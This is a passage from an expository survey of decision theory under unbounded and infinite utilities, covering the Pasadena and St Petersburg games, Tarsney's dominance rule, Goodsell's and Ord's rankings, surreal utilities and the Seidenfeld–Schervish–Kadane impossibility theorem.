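Every term is now half of the corresponding term in the original series, so the total is about 0.347. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so adding the terms in different orders can give any total. A lottery consists only of payoffs and their probabilities, which don't determine an order for adding them, so the Pasadena game has no expected value, finite or infinite.

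The Altadena game has no expected value either, for the same reason. Yet it pays 1 more than Pasadena however the coin lands, so it stochastically dominates Pasadena and is clearly better. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, uses this pair to show that expected utility theory can fail to rank options even when the right answer is obvious. He argues that proposed extensions of the theory often fail in the same way. Mark Colyvan's extension compares two acts by the expected difference between their payoffs, which here is 1. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* offers a revised version of it.

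### Tarsney's theory

Tarsney proposes that a person may choose any option that no other available option stochastically dominates. By itself, this rule permits too much. For example, it allows someone to choose a 0.51 probability of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 probability of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save anyone.

Tarsney's solution is to include the value that the person can't affect. Someone who cares about the total value in the world cares about the effects of their choice plus the background value that exists anyway, and they are very unsure how much background value there is. Tarsney assumes that it is independent of what they choose and of how the choice turns out.

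Suppose a gamble saves two lives with probability 1/2 and otherwise causes one death. If the person does nothing, the total is just the background value. For any level x, the gamble raises the total from below x to at least x if it succeeds and the background is at most two units below x. It lowers the total below x if it fails and the background is at x or less than one unit above. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble makes reaching x more likely if the background is more likely to be in the two-unit range than in the one-unit range. If the background could easily vary by thousands of lives, the two-unit range is about twice as likely. If the two-unit range is more likely for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

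It holds for every x only if the probability of extreme background values does not decline too quickly. An exponential decline is slow enough, but a normal distribution declines too fast. Tarsney proves that if the decline is slow enough, an option whose own effects have the higher expected value will dominate once the background is spread widely enough.

The spread can be modest. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that the background is within 500 lives of its most likely value, with exponential declines on both sides. They can do nothing or choose an option that causes one death with probability 1/2 and saves two lives with probability p. The option has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226.

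But dominance may not require a person to accept a tiny chance of a huge payoff. With the same background, a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives dominates saving one person for certain. A 0.5 percent chance does not, however many lives it might save, because it makes a very low total more likely. A person is also permitted to take a guaranteed 8 instead of the St Petersburg gamble, because the gamble leaves a 2.388 percent chance of a total more than 500 below the most likely background, compared with 2.383 percent for the guaranteed 8.

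The more uncertain people are, the less freedom this gives them. In the example, people may always choose either one certain life or a long shot if the long shot's probability is below about 0.6 percent. If the background were 10,000 times as spread out, the threshold would be about 6 in 10 million. Tarsney thinks a range of 500 lives is implausibly small for someone who cares about the whole world's value. Someone who is unsure what the entire universe contains may therefore have to accept many of the long shots that made expected value look fanatical.

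The theory has a large advantage over expected value because it can rank some gambles even when the background has no expected value. Tarsney illustrates this with the gamble that saves two or kills one, using a background that follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. Neither the gamble nor doing nothing then has an expected value, but the gamble still dominates.

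Like bounded utility, this approach has the problem that facts about distant places can affect what a person should do here. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first.

### Weak expectations

Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the Pasadena game by its average payoff over many plays. A gamble has a strong expectation if, with probability 1, the average payoff converges to some number as the plays continue. It has a weak expectation if there is some number such that, for any margin of error, the probability that the average is within that margin of the number approaches 1. Alexander (2011) explains in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that Pasadena has a weak expectation but no strong one. Its average payoff never stops making occasional large jumps, but at any given time after enough plays, it is very likely to be near ln 2. Altadena's weak expectation is 1 higher.

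Goodsell gives two conditions for a weak expectation. First, the expected value with gains capped at t and losses capped at −t must approach a limit as t grows. Second, the probability of a payoff beyond these caps must shrink faster than 1/t. St Petersburg fails both conditions. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game fails the second. It pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, so its products are the same as Pasadena's: 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. But the probability of a payoff beyond the caps is close to 1/t, so Arroyo has no weak expectation.

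Ranking gambles by weak expectation extends ordinary expected value without depending on the order in which outcomes are listed, but it leaves many gambles unranked. It is also unclear why someone who will play once should care about the average of a million plays. Alexander uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of a single play.

### Goodsell's theory

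Goodsell wants to rank every pair of lotteries. He keeps transitivity, unbounded utility, stochastic dominance and the finite version of the sure-thing principle, but gives up the infinite version. Under that version, if one act is at least as good as another given each of infinitely many possibilities, and better given some of them, it is better overall.

His reason comes from Barry Nalebuff's two-envelope paradox. Suppose two St Petersburg games use the same series of coin tosses. The early game starts with the first toss, and the late game starts with the second. The table compares the games once one knows when the first head after toss one appears.

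| first head after toss one | late game pays | early game pays (average) |
|---|---|---|
| toss 2 | 2 | 2 or 4, equally likely (3) |
| toss 3 | 4 | 2 or 8, equally likely (5) |
| toss 4 | 8 | 2 or 16, equally likely (9) |

The early game is worth 1 more than the other in every row of the table, so it is better by the principle for infinitely many cases. But both games offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so they are equally good.

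Goodsell shows that the problem remains even if lotteries with infinitely many outcomes can differ in value when their probabilities match. The argument adds a St Petersburg game that uses a separate coin, and lets m be the number of tosses needed by whichever of this game and the early game takes longer. Given any value of m, the two games have the same finitely many possible prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. The principle for infinitely many cases then makes them equally good overall. By the same reasoning, the separate game is as good as the late game, so the early and late games are equally good after all.

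To show that his remaining principles are consistent, Goodsell again caps gains at t and losses at −t. One lottery is ranked at least as good as another if its capped expected value is at least as high for every t beyond some point. With a cap of 1,024, the St Petersburg lottery has a capped expected value of 11, while the copy that pays 1 more has one of about 11.998. The copy's value is also higher at every larger cap.

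This method does not rank every pair of gambles. Consider a game that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The game's capped value keeps swinging between −2/3 and −1/3 as the cap rises. The method ranks the game above a sure −0.7 and below a sure −0.3, but can't compare it with a sure −0.5. Goodsell proves that one can fill all such gaps without breaking the other principles. The proof uses a non-constructive tool from set theory, so it shows that a complete ranking exists but does not describe one.

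Goodsell's principles also leave open whether some lotteries are worth their ordinary expected value. A lottery that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected value of 2, but any cap reduces it slightly, so the capping method ranks it below a sure 2. Goodsell accepts this as a reason to doubt expected value for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The usual justification for using expected value in these cases adds up infinitely many separate contributions, which is close to the reasoning that the two games discredit. *Decision theory unbound* (2024), the published version of this part of his work, presents the theory as evidence that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

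### Exact values from symmetry

Goodsell considers adding symmetry principles. If one lottery is better than another, it should stay better when we add the same amount to every payoff of both, or multiply every payoff of both by the same positive number. Multiplying every payoff by −1 should reverse the ranking. These principles concern replacing outcomes with different ones, so they do not follow from the fact that utility has no natural unit or zero point, which only lets us relabel the same outcomes with new numbers. They are consistent with Goodsell's other principles but do not follow from them.

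The symmetry principles imply that the game paying −2, 4, −8 and so on is worth −1/2. It pays −2 half the time and otherwise continues as a copy of itself with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the game were better than −1/2, the copy would be worse than 1, so the game would be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This is a contradiction, and supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar one. Since Goodsell assumes that any two lotteries are comparable, the game must be exactly as good as −1/2.

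Pasadena and Arroyo are both worth ln 2 if one also assumes a form of continuity. Roughly, if every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as B, and their expected difference from A shrinks to zero, then A is at least as good as B. So Goodsell can justify the value Easwaran gives Pasadena without appealing to repeated plays. People who doubt the symmetry principles for such strange gambles have no reason to accept these exact values, but they can keep the rest of the theory.

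### What the rankings cost

Anyone who values Pasadena at ln 2, about 0.693, must reject even Christiano's weak dominance, which compares an infinite mixture with a single fixed outcome. We can group the payoff for toss 1 with those for tosses 2, 4, 6 and 8. Multiplied by their probabilities, these payoffs are 1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/6 and −1/8, which add up to about −0.04, so the group is worse than 0. We can group the payoff for toss 3 with enough of the remaining losses to make another group worse than 0, and continuing this way puts every payoff in a group. Pasadena is then a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than 0, so weak dominance implies that it is no better than 0.

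The same thing happens with the lottery Christiano used to test indifference, which pays 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. It is Goodsell's alternating game with every payoff multiplied by −1/2, so symmetry makes it worth 1/4. But its outcomes can be grouped into pairs that are each worth 0, so Goodsell has to say that a mixture of lotteries each exactly as good as 0 can be better than 0.

This also affects how a person responds to information. Suppose they can play St Petersburg or, using a different coin, the copy that pays 1 more. The copy is better. But they know before choosing that once they learned the copy's result, whatever it was, they would rather have had the original game, like Christiano's player who would exchange any result. Goodsell calls this shocking but thinks it may just be one more surprising feature of infinite cases.

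Stochastic dominance without any further ranking also works for infinite mixtures. If each part of one mixture dominates the corresponding part of another, the whole mixture dominates too, because its chance of reaching any level is a weighted average of the parts' chances. Christiano's contradiction doesn't arise, because the ranking doesn't satisfy his definition of unbounded utility, which requires that at every step a gamble with equal chances of X0 and the next outcome be better than the current outcome. With any fixed background, the gamble eventually stops dominating the current outcome, because the current outcome is much more likely to reach half its own value. Under Tarsney's rule, a person offered the devil's trades may therefore reach a point where both accepting and refusing are permissible, so the rule gives little help in deciding when to stop.

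Stochastic dominance also conflicts with the idea that a prospect's value depends only on what it offers each person. Goodsell imagines that God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then presses either a red or a blue button at random. The blue button will create 2^n happy people on Saturn. Someone must decide which button will also create 2^n happy people on Jupiter. If they choose red, there will be 2, 4, 8, ... new people with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... If they choose blue, there will be no new people with probability 1/2, and 4, 8, 16, ... with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... Red dominates if additional happy lives are good, even though no possible person is more likely to exist under red than under blue. Goodsell concludes that value can't depend only on each person's prospects. He admits that this somewhat weakens the case for unbounded utility, because some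 of the most natural arguments for unbounded utility assume that value does depend only on those prospects.

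## Worlds of infinite value and infinite numbers for them

Every prize in the St Petersburg gamble has finite value, and only the average is infinite. A single world could also have infinite value, for example if it contained an eternal afterlife or infinitely many happy people. Objections to unbounded utility do not always apply to infinite value. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann discusses the economist Robert Aumann's argument that it is unreasonable to give up a long and happy life for near-certain death and a tiny chance of something better. Unbounded utility implies that some prize would justify this. But someone can consistently think that a long and happy life is infinitely better than death and that nothing is better than such a life.

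Such a person also escapes Christiano's first proof, but they still need some way to calculate with infinite utilities.

### One symbol for infinity

The simplest method adds a single value, ∞, to the ordinary numbers. Adding or subtracting a finite number leaves ∞ unchanged, and so does multiplying it by any positive probability. If heaven has value ∞, a one-in-a-million chance of heaven is therefore worth as much as heaven for certain. Hájek used this to object to Pascal's wager, because tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God then has the same expected value as simply believing.

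Chen and Rubio (2020) give a similar example in *Surreal Decisions*. A fair coin yields infinite utility on heads. On tails, it yields a utility of 10,000, 0 or −10,000, depending on the version. The first version is clearly the best and the last the worst, but all three have infinite expected utility.

If tails means hell, with a utility of −∞, the expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, one could argue equally well that the difference is 0 or 1. So the calculation can't even rank a 90 percent chance of heaven and a 10 percent chance of hell above the reverse.

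The infinite numbers most familiar from set theory are not much help in measuring the value of infinite worlds. Cardinal numbers measure the size of sets, and adding 1 to an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged. Ordinal numbers describe positions in a sequence. They distinguish ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, from ω + 1, but 1 + ω equals ω, so sums depend on the order of the terms.

### Counting infinitely many people

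A world can lack a utility even without any uncertainty. Wilkinson (2020) notes in *Infinite aggregation and risk* that a widely accepted model of cosmology implies that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many instances of every physically possible small-scale event, including pleasures and pains.

Suppose infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many have −1. If we count them alternately, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The total rises without limit if we count two happy people for each unhappy one, and falls without limit if we do the reverse. Each method reaches every person eventually, so it is unclear why any of them should give the true total. The Pasadena game has the same problem with its payoffs, but this world involves no gamble.

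Instead of adding up welfare, one could compare worlds person by person. If the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first seems better. This is called the Pareto principle. It also seems that rearranging welfare levels among people should leave a world equally good. These two principles conflict in infinite worlds. For example, if each whole number, positive, negative or zero, is the welfare level of exactly one person, raising everyone's welfare by 1 makes everyone better off, but it also just rearranges the same levels among the same people.

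| person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| welfare before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| welfare after | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Everyone gains, so the Pareto principle implies that the world has improved. But exactly one person has each whole-number level of welfare both before and after the change, so the change only affects who has which level.

Most of the proposals below give up indifference to rearrangement, at least when it involves infinitely many people. This seems reasonable in some cases. Suppose 99 percent of people on each of infinitely many planets are happy and the rest are miserable. Rearranging their welfare can make 99 percent on each planet miserable, and few would call the two worlds equally good. A person can still be indifferent to rearrangements of finitely many people. However, *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) cites proofs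 that any ranking of infinite sequences of welfare that combines this weaker indifference with the Pareto principle either leaves some pairs unranked or requires the axiom of choice.

### How hyperreal numbers work

The hyperreal numbers extend the ordinary (real) numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be represented by an endless list of ordinary numbers. The list 5, 5, 5, … represents 5, and the list 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, which is different from the ordinal ω.

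We do arithmetic one place at a time. For example, ω + 5 is 6, 7, 8, …, and 2ω is 2, 4, 6, …. The number ω is greater than 1,000 because its list exceeds 1,000 from the 1,001st place onwards, and it is greater than every ordinary number for the same reason. Its reciprocal, 1/ω, is 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. This is an infinitesimal because it is above zero but below every positive ordinary number.

Two lists represent the same hyperreal if the set of places where they agree is large, according to a fixed rule for which sets count as large. Every set that omits only finitely many places must be large, so lists that differ in only finitely many places represent the same hyperreal. This condition alone doesn't determine how to treat 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which agrees with 1, 1, 1, … in the odd places and with 0, 0, 0, … in the even ones. The rule must therefore also count, for any set, either that set or the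 set of all other places as large, but not both. Finally, any set that contains a large set must be large, and so must the overlap of any two large sets.

Such a rule is called a free ultrafilter. If it classifies the odd places as large, the list 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1. Otherwise, the list equals 0. Many such rules exist, but proving this requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one out.

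Hyperreals obey the usual laws of algebra, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

### Ord's values for infinite worlds

Suppose a world contains some amount of value at each of an endless series of times. Ord proposes using the running totals of this infinite sum as the list that represents a hyperreal.

| value at each time | running totals | hyperreal value |
|---|---|---|
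| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1, −2, 3, −4, … | 1, −1, 2, −2, … | (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2 |

Any improvement at any time raises the total, so the method satisfies the Pareto principle. Rearranging the values at finitely many times doesn't change the total, but rearranging them at infinitely many times can. Even a delay can lower the total, since inserting an empty period at the start of 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is worth ω less. Ord accepts this because taking 1 from every period of the original sequence produces the same result, and that must count as a loss.

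The world in the last row has a positive value if the set of odd places is large and a negative value if the set of even places is. Ord treats a claim as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter. By this standard, the world's value is certainly not finite, but it is indeterminate whether the world is better than an empty one.

One world is better than another under every ultrafilter exactly when its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Economists already use this test, called the overtaking criterion, to compare infinite futures. Ord concedes that hyperreals therefore add no new rankings unless one commits to a particular ultrafilter. They do, however, let one calculate how much better one world is than another.

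The method requires an order in which to add things up, which time provides but space does not. Ord suggests adding up the value inside a growing sphere, but this requires a starting point, and physicists generally think the universe has no privileged centre. He does not see how to apply the method to an infinite collection of people who have no positions.

### Ord's value for the St Petersburg gamble

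Ord applies the same method to gambles by going through the possible payoffs in increasing order and adding up each payoff multiplied by its probability. In the St Petersburg gamble, the payoffs 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and the other whole numbers contribute nothing.

| payoffs counted up to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

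The total up to any number n is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The gamble's value, V, is therefore the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction of ω. If we added the contributions toss by toss instead, the totals would be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the gamble would be worth ω. Ord notes that the value depends on the order in which we add the contributions, and chooses to add them in order of payoff.

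A 50% chance of the gamble, and otherwise nothing, halves every running total, so it is worth exactly V/2. In general, a probability p of the gamble is worth pV. Since V is infinite, V/2 is less than V by an infinite amount, and someone who uses Ord's values prefers the gamble to a small chance of it.

Under these values, if heaven is worth ω, any positive chance of it that isn't infinitesimal is better than getting the St Petersburg gamble for certain. This violates continuity unless the theory allows infinitesimal probabilities. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical in this sense. He suspects the solution is that morality can demand only so much, so a person may sometimes choose the worse option.

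Changing the payoffs causes more trouble than changing the probabilities. If we double every prize, the contributions become 2 each at 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the total is 2V − 2 instead of 2V. Ord's method also has difficulty with the copy of the gamble discussed earlier, which always pays 1 more. If we count payoffs up to 8, the original totals 3 and the copy 2.75, because the copy's payoff of 9 is left out. If we count up to 9, the original totals 3 and the copy 3.875. The original is ahead whenever the count stops at a power of 2, so if the powers of 2 are a large set under the ultrafilter, the copy is worth slightly less than the original, even though it always pays more. Goodsell's caps avoid this problem because payoffs above the cap count as equal to the cap instead of being omitted.

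Ord recognises that changes to payoffs are a weakness and suggests adding up the gamble's value by probability, from its worst outcomes to its best. The copy then comes out better, and doubling the prizes doubles the value. But a half chance of the gamble is not worth half as much as the gamble itself. If we stop before the best eighth of the probability, for example, the gamble is worth 3 while a half chance of it is worth 1, not 1.5.

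Ord hopes for a version in which value is proportional to both probabilities and payoffs, but this can't work exactly for the St Petersburg gamble. The gamble is an even chance of 2 or another St Petersburg gamble with every prize doubled. Exact proportionality would therefore require

V = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2V = 1 + V

and no hyperreal number equals itself plus 1.

Ord also gives up the principle that a gamble should not be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. Someone who follows his values would trade a guaranteed outcome worth V for the St Petersburg gamble, even though they know the gamble will pay a finite amount and they will regret the trade. He points out that any finite value for the gamble would be too low, because a version that stops after enough tosses is worth more.

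### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Each surreal number fills a gap between two sets of numbers already constructed. The first is 0, which has nothing on either side. The next two are 1, with 0 on its left, and −1, with 0 on its right. Continuing past every finite step gives ω, which has 0, 1, 2, 3, … on its left and nothing on its right, and 1/ω, which lies between 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/4, ….

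Surreal numbers also obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so they can rank all of Chen and Rubio's coin tosses. If heaven is worth ω, the three versions with finite payoffs on tails are worth 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000. If hell is worth −ω, a gamble between heaven and hell is worth 0.8ω with a 90 percent chance of heaven, 0 with a 50 percent chance and −0.8ω with a 10 percent chance. Choosing to believe in God is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, contrary to Hájek's objection. But if several possible gods reward different believers, the best choice depends on how likely each god is, so the wager doesn't give everyone a reason to adopt the same religion.

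Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. It keeps the completeness and transitivity axioms but allows surreal probabilities in the continuity and independence axioms. A person who ranks a finite good between nothing and heaven must then consider it exactly as good as some infinitesimal chance of heaven. They illustrate infinitesimal probabilities with someone who would gladly take a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets but would pay nothing for one.

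Unlike hyperreals, surreals don't require choosing an ultrafilter. But Ord's method calculates an infinite value from finite parts, while Chen and Rubio start with infinite values and combine them. Their theory covers only finitely many states, so it assigns no value to the St Petersburg gamble. It also doesn't explain why heaven should be worth ω rather than 2ω or the square root of ω, which matters when one infinite good competes with another.

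Lehmann questions whether small differences should matter next to infinite ones. Suppose two lotteries offer the same chance of a holiday in Hawaii, and one also offers a magazine as a consolation prize. He thinks a person focused on the holiday could reasonably be indifferent between them. In his theory, utilities can be hyperreal, but one positive utility counts as larger than another only if the difference is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger one. A coin flip that gives heaven on heads is still worse than heaven for certain, but adding 10,000 to the payoff on tails doesn't make the flip any better. The theory therefore violates independence, which Chen and Rubio want to keep.

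### Wilkinson's ranking without numbers

Wilkinson ranks lotteries over infinite worlds without giving each world a value. He begins with worlds that contain the same locations, which could be people or points in space and time. Suppose someone can save one person or five others, and infinitely many other people are unaffected. Neither world has a finite total, but the differences between them add up to 4 in favour of saving five. When the differences add up to the same total in any order, the world with the advantage is better.

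This comparison doesn't assign each world a number, so one can't simply average the values of the worlds in a lottery. Frank Arntzenius, Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham have each proposed averaging at every location first. One calculates the expected value for each person separately, treats the results as a single world, and compares that world with the alternatives.

Wilkinson objects with a case he calls Egregious Energy. A new energy source will benefit some people for a while, but its pollution will harm everyone who comes later, forever. The table gives each person's gain or loss compared with not using the energy source.

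| probability | person 1 | persons 2–3 | persons 4–7 | persons 8–15 | later people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 each | −1/4 each | −1/8 each | harmed |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 each | −1/4 each | −1/8 each | harmed |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 each | −1/8 each | harmed |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 each | harmed |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| expected value | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | positive |

Every person has a positive expected gain, so averaging by location favours the energy source. But in each row, infinitely many groups come after the lucky one and each loses 1 in total, so the energy source is certain to make the world infinitely worse.

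Wilkinson finds it undeniable that a lottery is worse if every possible result is worse. He admits that some people will find it more plausible to choose what gives every individual better prospects, but he argues that a decision theory should help people get what they ultimately care about, which here is the value of the whole world. He also points out that in the first row, the gain of 2 cancels the losses of persons 2 to 7, so a world in which persons 1 to 7 have 0 and everyone else is unchanged would be equally good. Making the same replacement in every row leaves nobody with a positive expected gain, and averaging by location now counts against the energy source, even though replacing worlds with equally good ones should not reverse the ranking of a lottery.

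Hyperreals can lead to the same result. If we average the running totals across all the rows in the table, the averages rise towards 2, so the energy source is worth a positive amount even though every row has a negative infinite value. Wilkinson notes that Bostrom's earlier hyperreal proposal is effectively equivalent to averaging by location. Ord's method does not include this calculation, because it adds up infinitely many ordinary numbers but not infinitely many hyperreals.

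Wilkinson proposes averaging the differences between whole worlds instead. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of the worlds 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and the alternative is a world with 1 everywhere. Compared with the worst of the three worlds, the best is 5 better and the alternative is 2 better. The lottery is 2.5 better on average, so it is better than the alternative. In Egregious Energy, every row is infinitely worse than doing nothing, so under this rule it is better not to use the energy source.

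If the worlds differ by infinite amounts, Wilkinson compares the differences with each other. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of value 3 at every location or 0 at every location, and the alternative is a world with values 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Compared with the alternative, the lottery gives an even chance of losing 1, 0, 1, 0, … or gaining 2, 3, 2, 3, …. The possible gain is at least twice the possible loss at every location, so the lottery is better. Wilkinson shows that this rule follows from stochastic dominance, independence and two principles that extend ordinary expected value to infinite worlds.

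The rule leaves many lotteries unranked. If the better world in the last example has 2 everywhere and a probability slightly below one half, the possible gain is 1, 2, 1, 2, …. Weighted by probability, the gain is slightly smaller than the possible loss at half the locations and much larger at the rest, so the differences have no definite sum. Wilkinson replies that a stronger method of comparing worlds could settle such cases, for example one that uses the locations' positions in space. His rule also requires every world in both lotteries to contain the same locations, which people unsure of the universe's size can't assume.

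### Whether larger number systems remove the contradictions

Christiano's proofs apply whatever numbers measure utility, and *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* adds that consistency is even harder to achieve for lotteries with hyperreal values. A world worth ω² is infinitely better than one worth ω, a world worth ω³ is infinitely better again, and so on. An even chance of the next world or nothing is therefore always better than the current one for certain, so these worlds satisfy Christiano's definition of unbounded utility. Having a single best outcome avoids his first proof, but the proof applies again once larger and larger infinities are allowed.

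Ord's values for gambles with finite payoffs can't satisfy all the premises either. They give Christiano's lottery L a single value, so L is not better than itself, and Ord has to reject dominance over infinite mixtures. In the follow-up proof, G is a 3/4 chance of H, and Ord's method makes G worth exactly three quarters as much as H. This satisfies the principle of intermediate mixtures, so he must again reject dominance, this time even a very weak form of it. For the lottery that pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, the ultrafilter determines whether the value is positive or negative.

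Chen and Rubio avoid the contradiction by considering only finitely many states, but ordinary unbounded utility is also consistent under that restriction. Their surreal numbers solve the problem of infinitely valuable outcomes but not the problem of infinitely many outcomes.

Ord argues that it would be rash to bound utility or discount the future merely because infinite sums are hard to handle. This is a good reply to anyone whose only complaint is that infinite gambles all have the same expected value, but not to someone who prefers bounded utility because it preserves dominance.

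One of Christiano's readers, who supports hyperreal utilities, agrees that they do not solve the problems with St Petersburg gambles. The reader still thinks they are an excellent way to compare universes, though not necessarily lotteries over universes. This view is consistent with the proofs, which concern mixtures of outcomes. It also fits Ord's results, since a sequence of times provides an order for adding things up, whereas the outcomes of a lottery come in no particular order.

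But even ranking worlds becomes difficult when their parts have infinite value too. Ord considers a world that contains ω units of value at each of infinitely many times. Its total would seem to be ω × ω, or ω². But his method also gives that value to a world containing 1, 3, 5, 7, … units at successive times, because the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The first world is infinitely better than the second at every moment, so the two should not have the same value. Ord suggests adding up value over regions of space and time that grow in every direction at once, but this would still make the two worlds equally good.

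## Preferences that depend on more than the probability distribution

Bounded utility, restricted beliefs and Goodsell's rankings all keep the distribution claim, which holds that acts giving outcomes the same probabilities are equally good. A person can instead reject this claim and care about which outcome occurs in which state of the world. This looks like superstition when the prizes are ordinary, but there is an argument for it in the case of St Petersburg gambles.

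### Two gambles worth more together than apart

Let X be the St Petersburg gamble, and toss a separate fair coin. Gamble Y pays 2 on heads and twice the result of X on tails. Gamble Z pays twice the result of X on heads and 2 on tails.

Y has the same distribution as X. It pays 2 half the time, and otherwise it doubles the prizes of X, so it pays 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The same is true of Z. Now suppose someone holds both Y and Z and collects both payoffs. (The plus sign below adds payoffs, whereas in Christiano's proofs it combined chances.)

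| coin | X | probability | Y | Z | Y + Z | 2 + 2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| tails | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| heads | 4 | 1/8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| tails | 4 | 1/8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| heads | 8 | 1/16 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| tails | 8 | 1/16 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 18 |

Whatever happens, Y + Z pays exactly 2 + 2X. Suppose that gambles with the same distribution have the same value, v, and that the value of holding two gambles is the sum of their values. Then Y + Z is worth 2v, while 2 + 2X is worth 2 + 2v. They are the same payoffs in every state, so

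2v = 2 + 2v

and no ordinary or hyperreal number satisfies this. The symbol ∞ does, but it also makes X with a bonus of 1 no better than X.

Someone who keeps the distribution claim has to give up addition. On their view, Y and Z are each exactly as good as X, but the average of Y and Z is always X + 1, which is better than X because it stochastically dominates X.

Someone who keeps the rule that values add has to say that Y and Z together are worth 2 more than two copies of X. If they treat heads and tails alike, Y and Z are each worth v + 1. Yet Y is an ordinary St Petersburg game in which the separate coin supplies the first toss and X supplies the rest. Putting another toss in front of Y gives a game worth v + 2, and so on. All these games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, but their values differ according to where each one starts in a series of tosses. Someone who is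 offered just one of them, and knows only that the coin is fair, cannot tell which value applies.

### The theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane

The argument above assumes that gambles have values that we can add. In 2009, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a result that assumes only preferences. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* gives a simplified version with the conditions below. A − B is the act that pays, in each state, what A pays minus what B pays, and 0 is the act that pays nothing in any state. A person is indifferent between two acts if they prefer neither.

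- Ordering: nobody prefers an act to itself, and preference is transitive. Indifference is transitive too, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is indifferent between A and C. (The technical name for this last part is negative transitivity.)
- Coherent indifference: someone who is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between A − B, B − A and 0.
- Coherent strict preference: if there is some fixed positive amount by which A beats B, or more, in every state, the person prefers A. This applies when the choice of act does not affect the probabilities of the states.

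According to the theorem, no one can satisfy all three conditions and also be indifferent between every pair of acts with the same distribution. The proof uses X, Y and Z as follows.

1. The three gambles have the same distribution, so the person is indifferent between any two of them.
2. By coherent indifference, they are indifferent between Y − X and 0, and between X − Z and 0.
3. Indifference is transitive, so they are indifferent between Y − X and X − Z.
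4. By coherent indifference again, they are indifferent between (Y − X) − (X − Z) and 0.
5. But (Y − X) − (X − Z) is Y + Z − 2X, which pays 2 in every state. By coherent strict preference, they prefer it to 0, which contradicts step 4.

Measuring value with larger or stranger numbers can't help, because the proof doesn't use any measure of value. If utility is bounded, however, X does not exist, so bounding utility helps.

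Seidenfeld and colleagues respond by giving up the distribution claim, while Meacham keeps it and denies that indifference is transitive. He distinguishes two situations that the definition of indifference treats as one. A person might think two acts exactly equal in value, so that adding any small bonus to one would make them prefer it. Or they might have no preference because they can't compare the acts. The act Y − X seems to belong to the second kind. On tails it gains X, and on heads it loses X − 2, so its possible gains and losses are both unlimited, and it is unclear how to compare it with getting nothing.

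Suppose Y′ is the same as Y except that it pays 0 on heads instead of 2. Then Y′ − X is just as hard to compare with 0 as Y − X is. But Y − X is better than Y′ − X, since it pays 2 more on heads and the same on tails. So someone could have no preference between Y − X and 0, or between Y′ − X and 0, and still prefer Y − X to Y′ − X.

This is a plausible reason to reject the ordering condition. The proof still fails if we read "indifferent" more strictly, as "exactly equal in value", because Meacham's theory then violates coherent indifference. On that theory, X and Y are exactly equal in value, but Y − X is not exactly equal to 0. The drawback is that some acts cannot be placed on a single scale of value, which Goodsell's complete ranking was meant to avoid.

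### Whether anything besides the chances could matter

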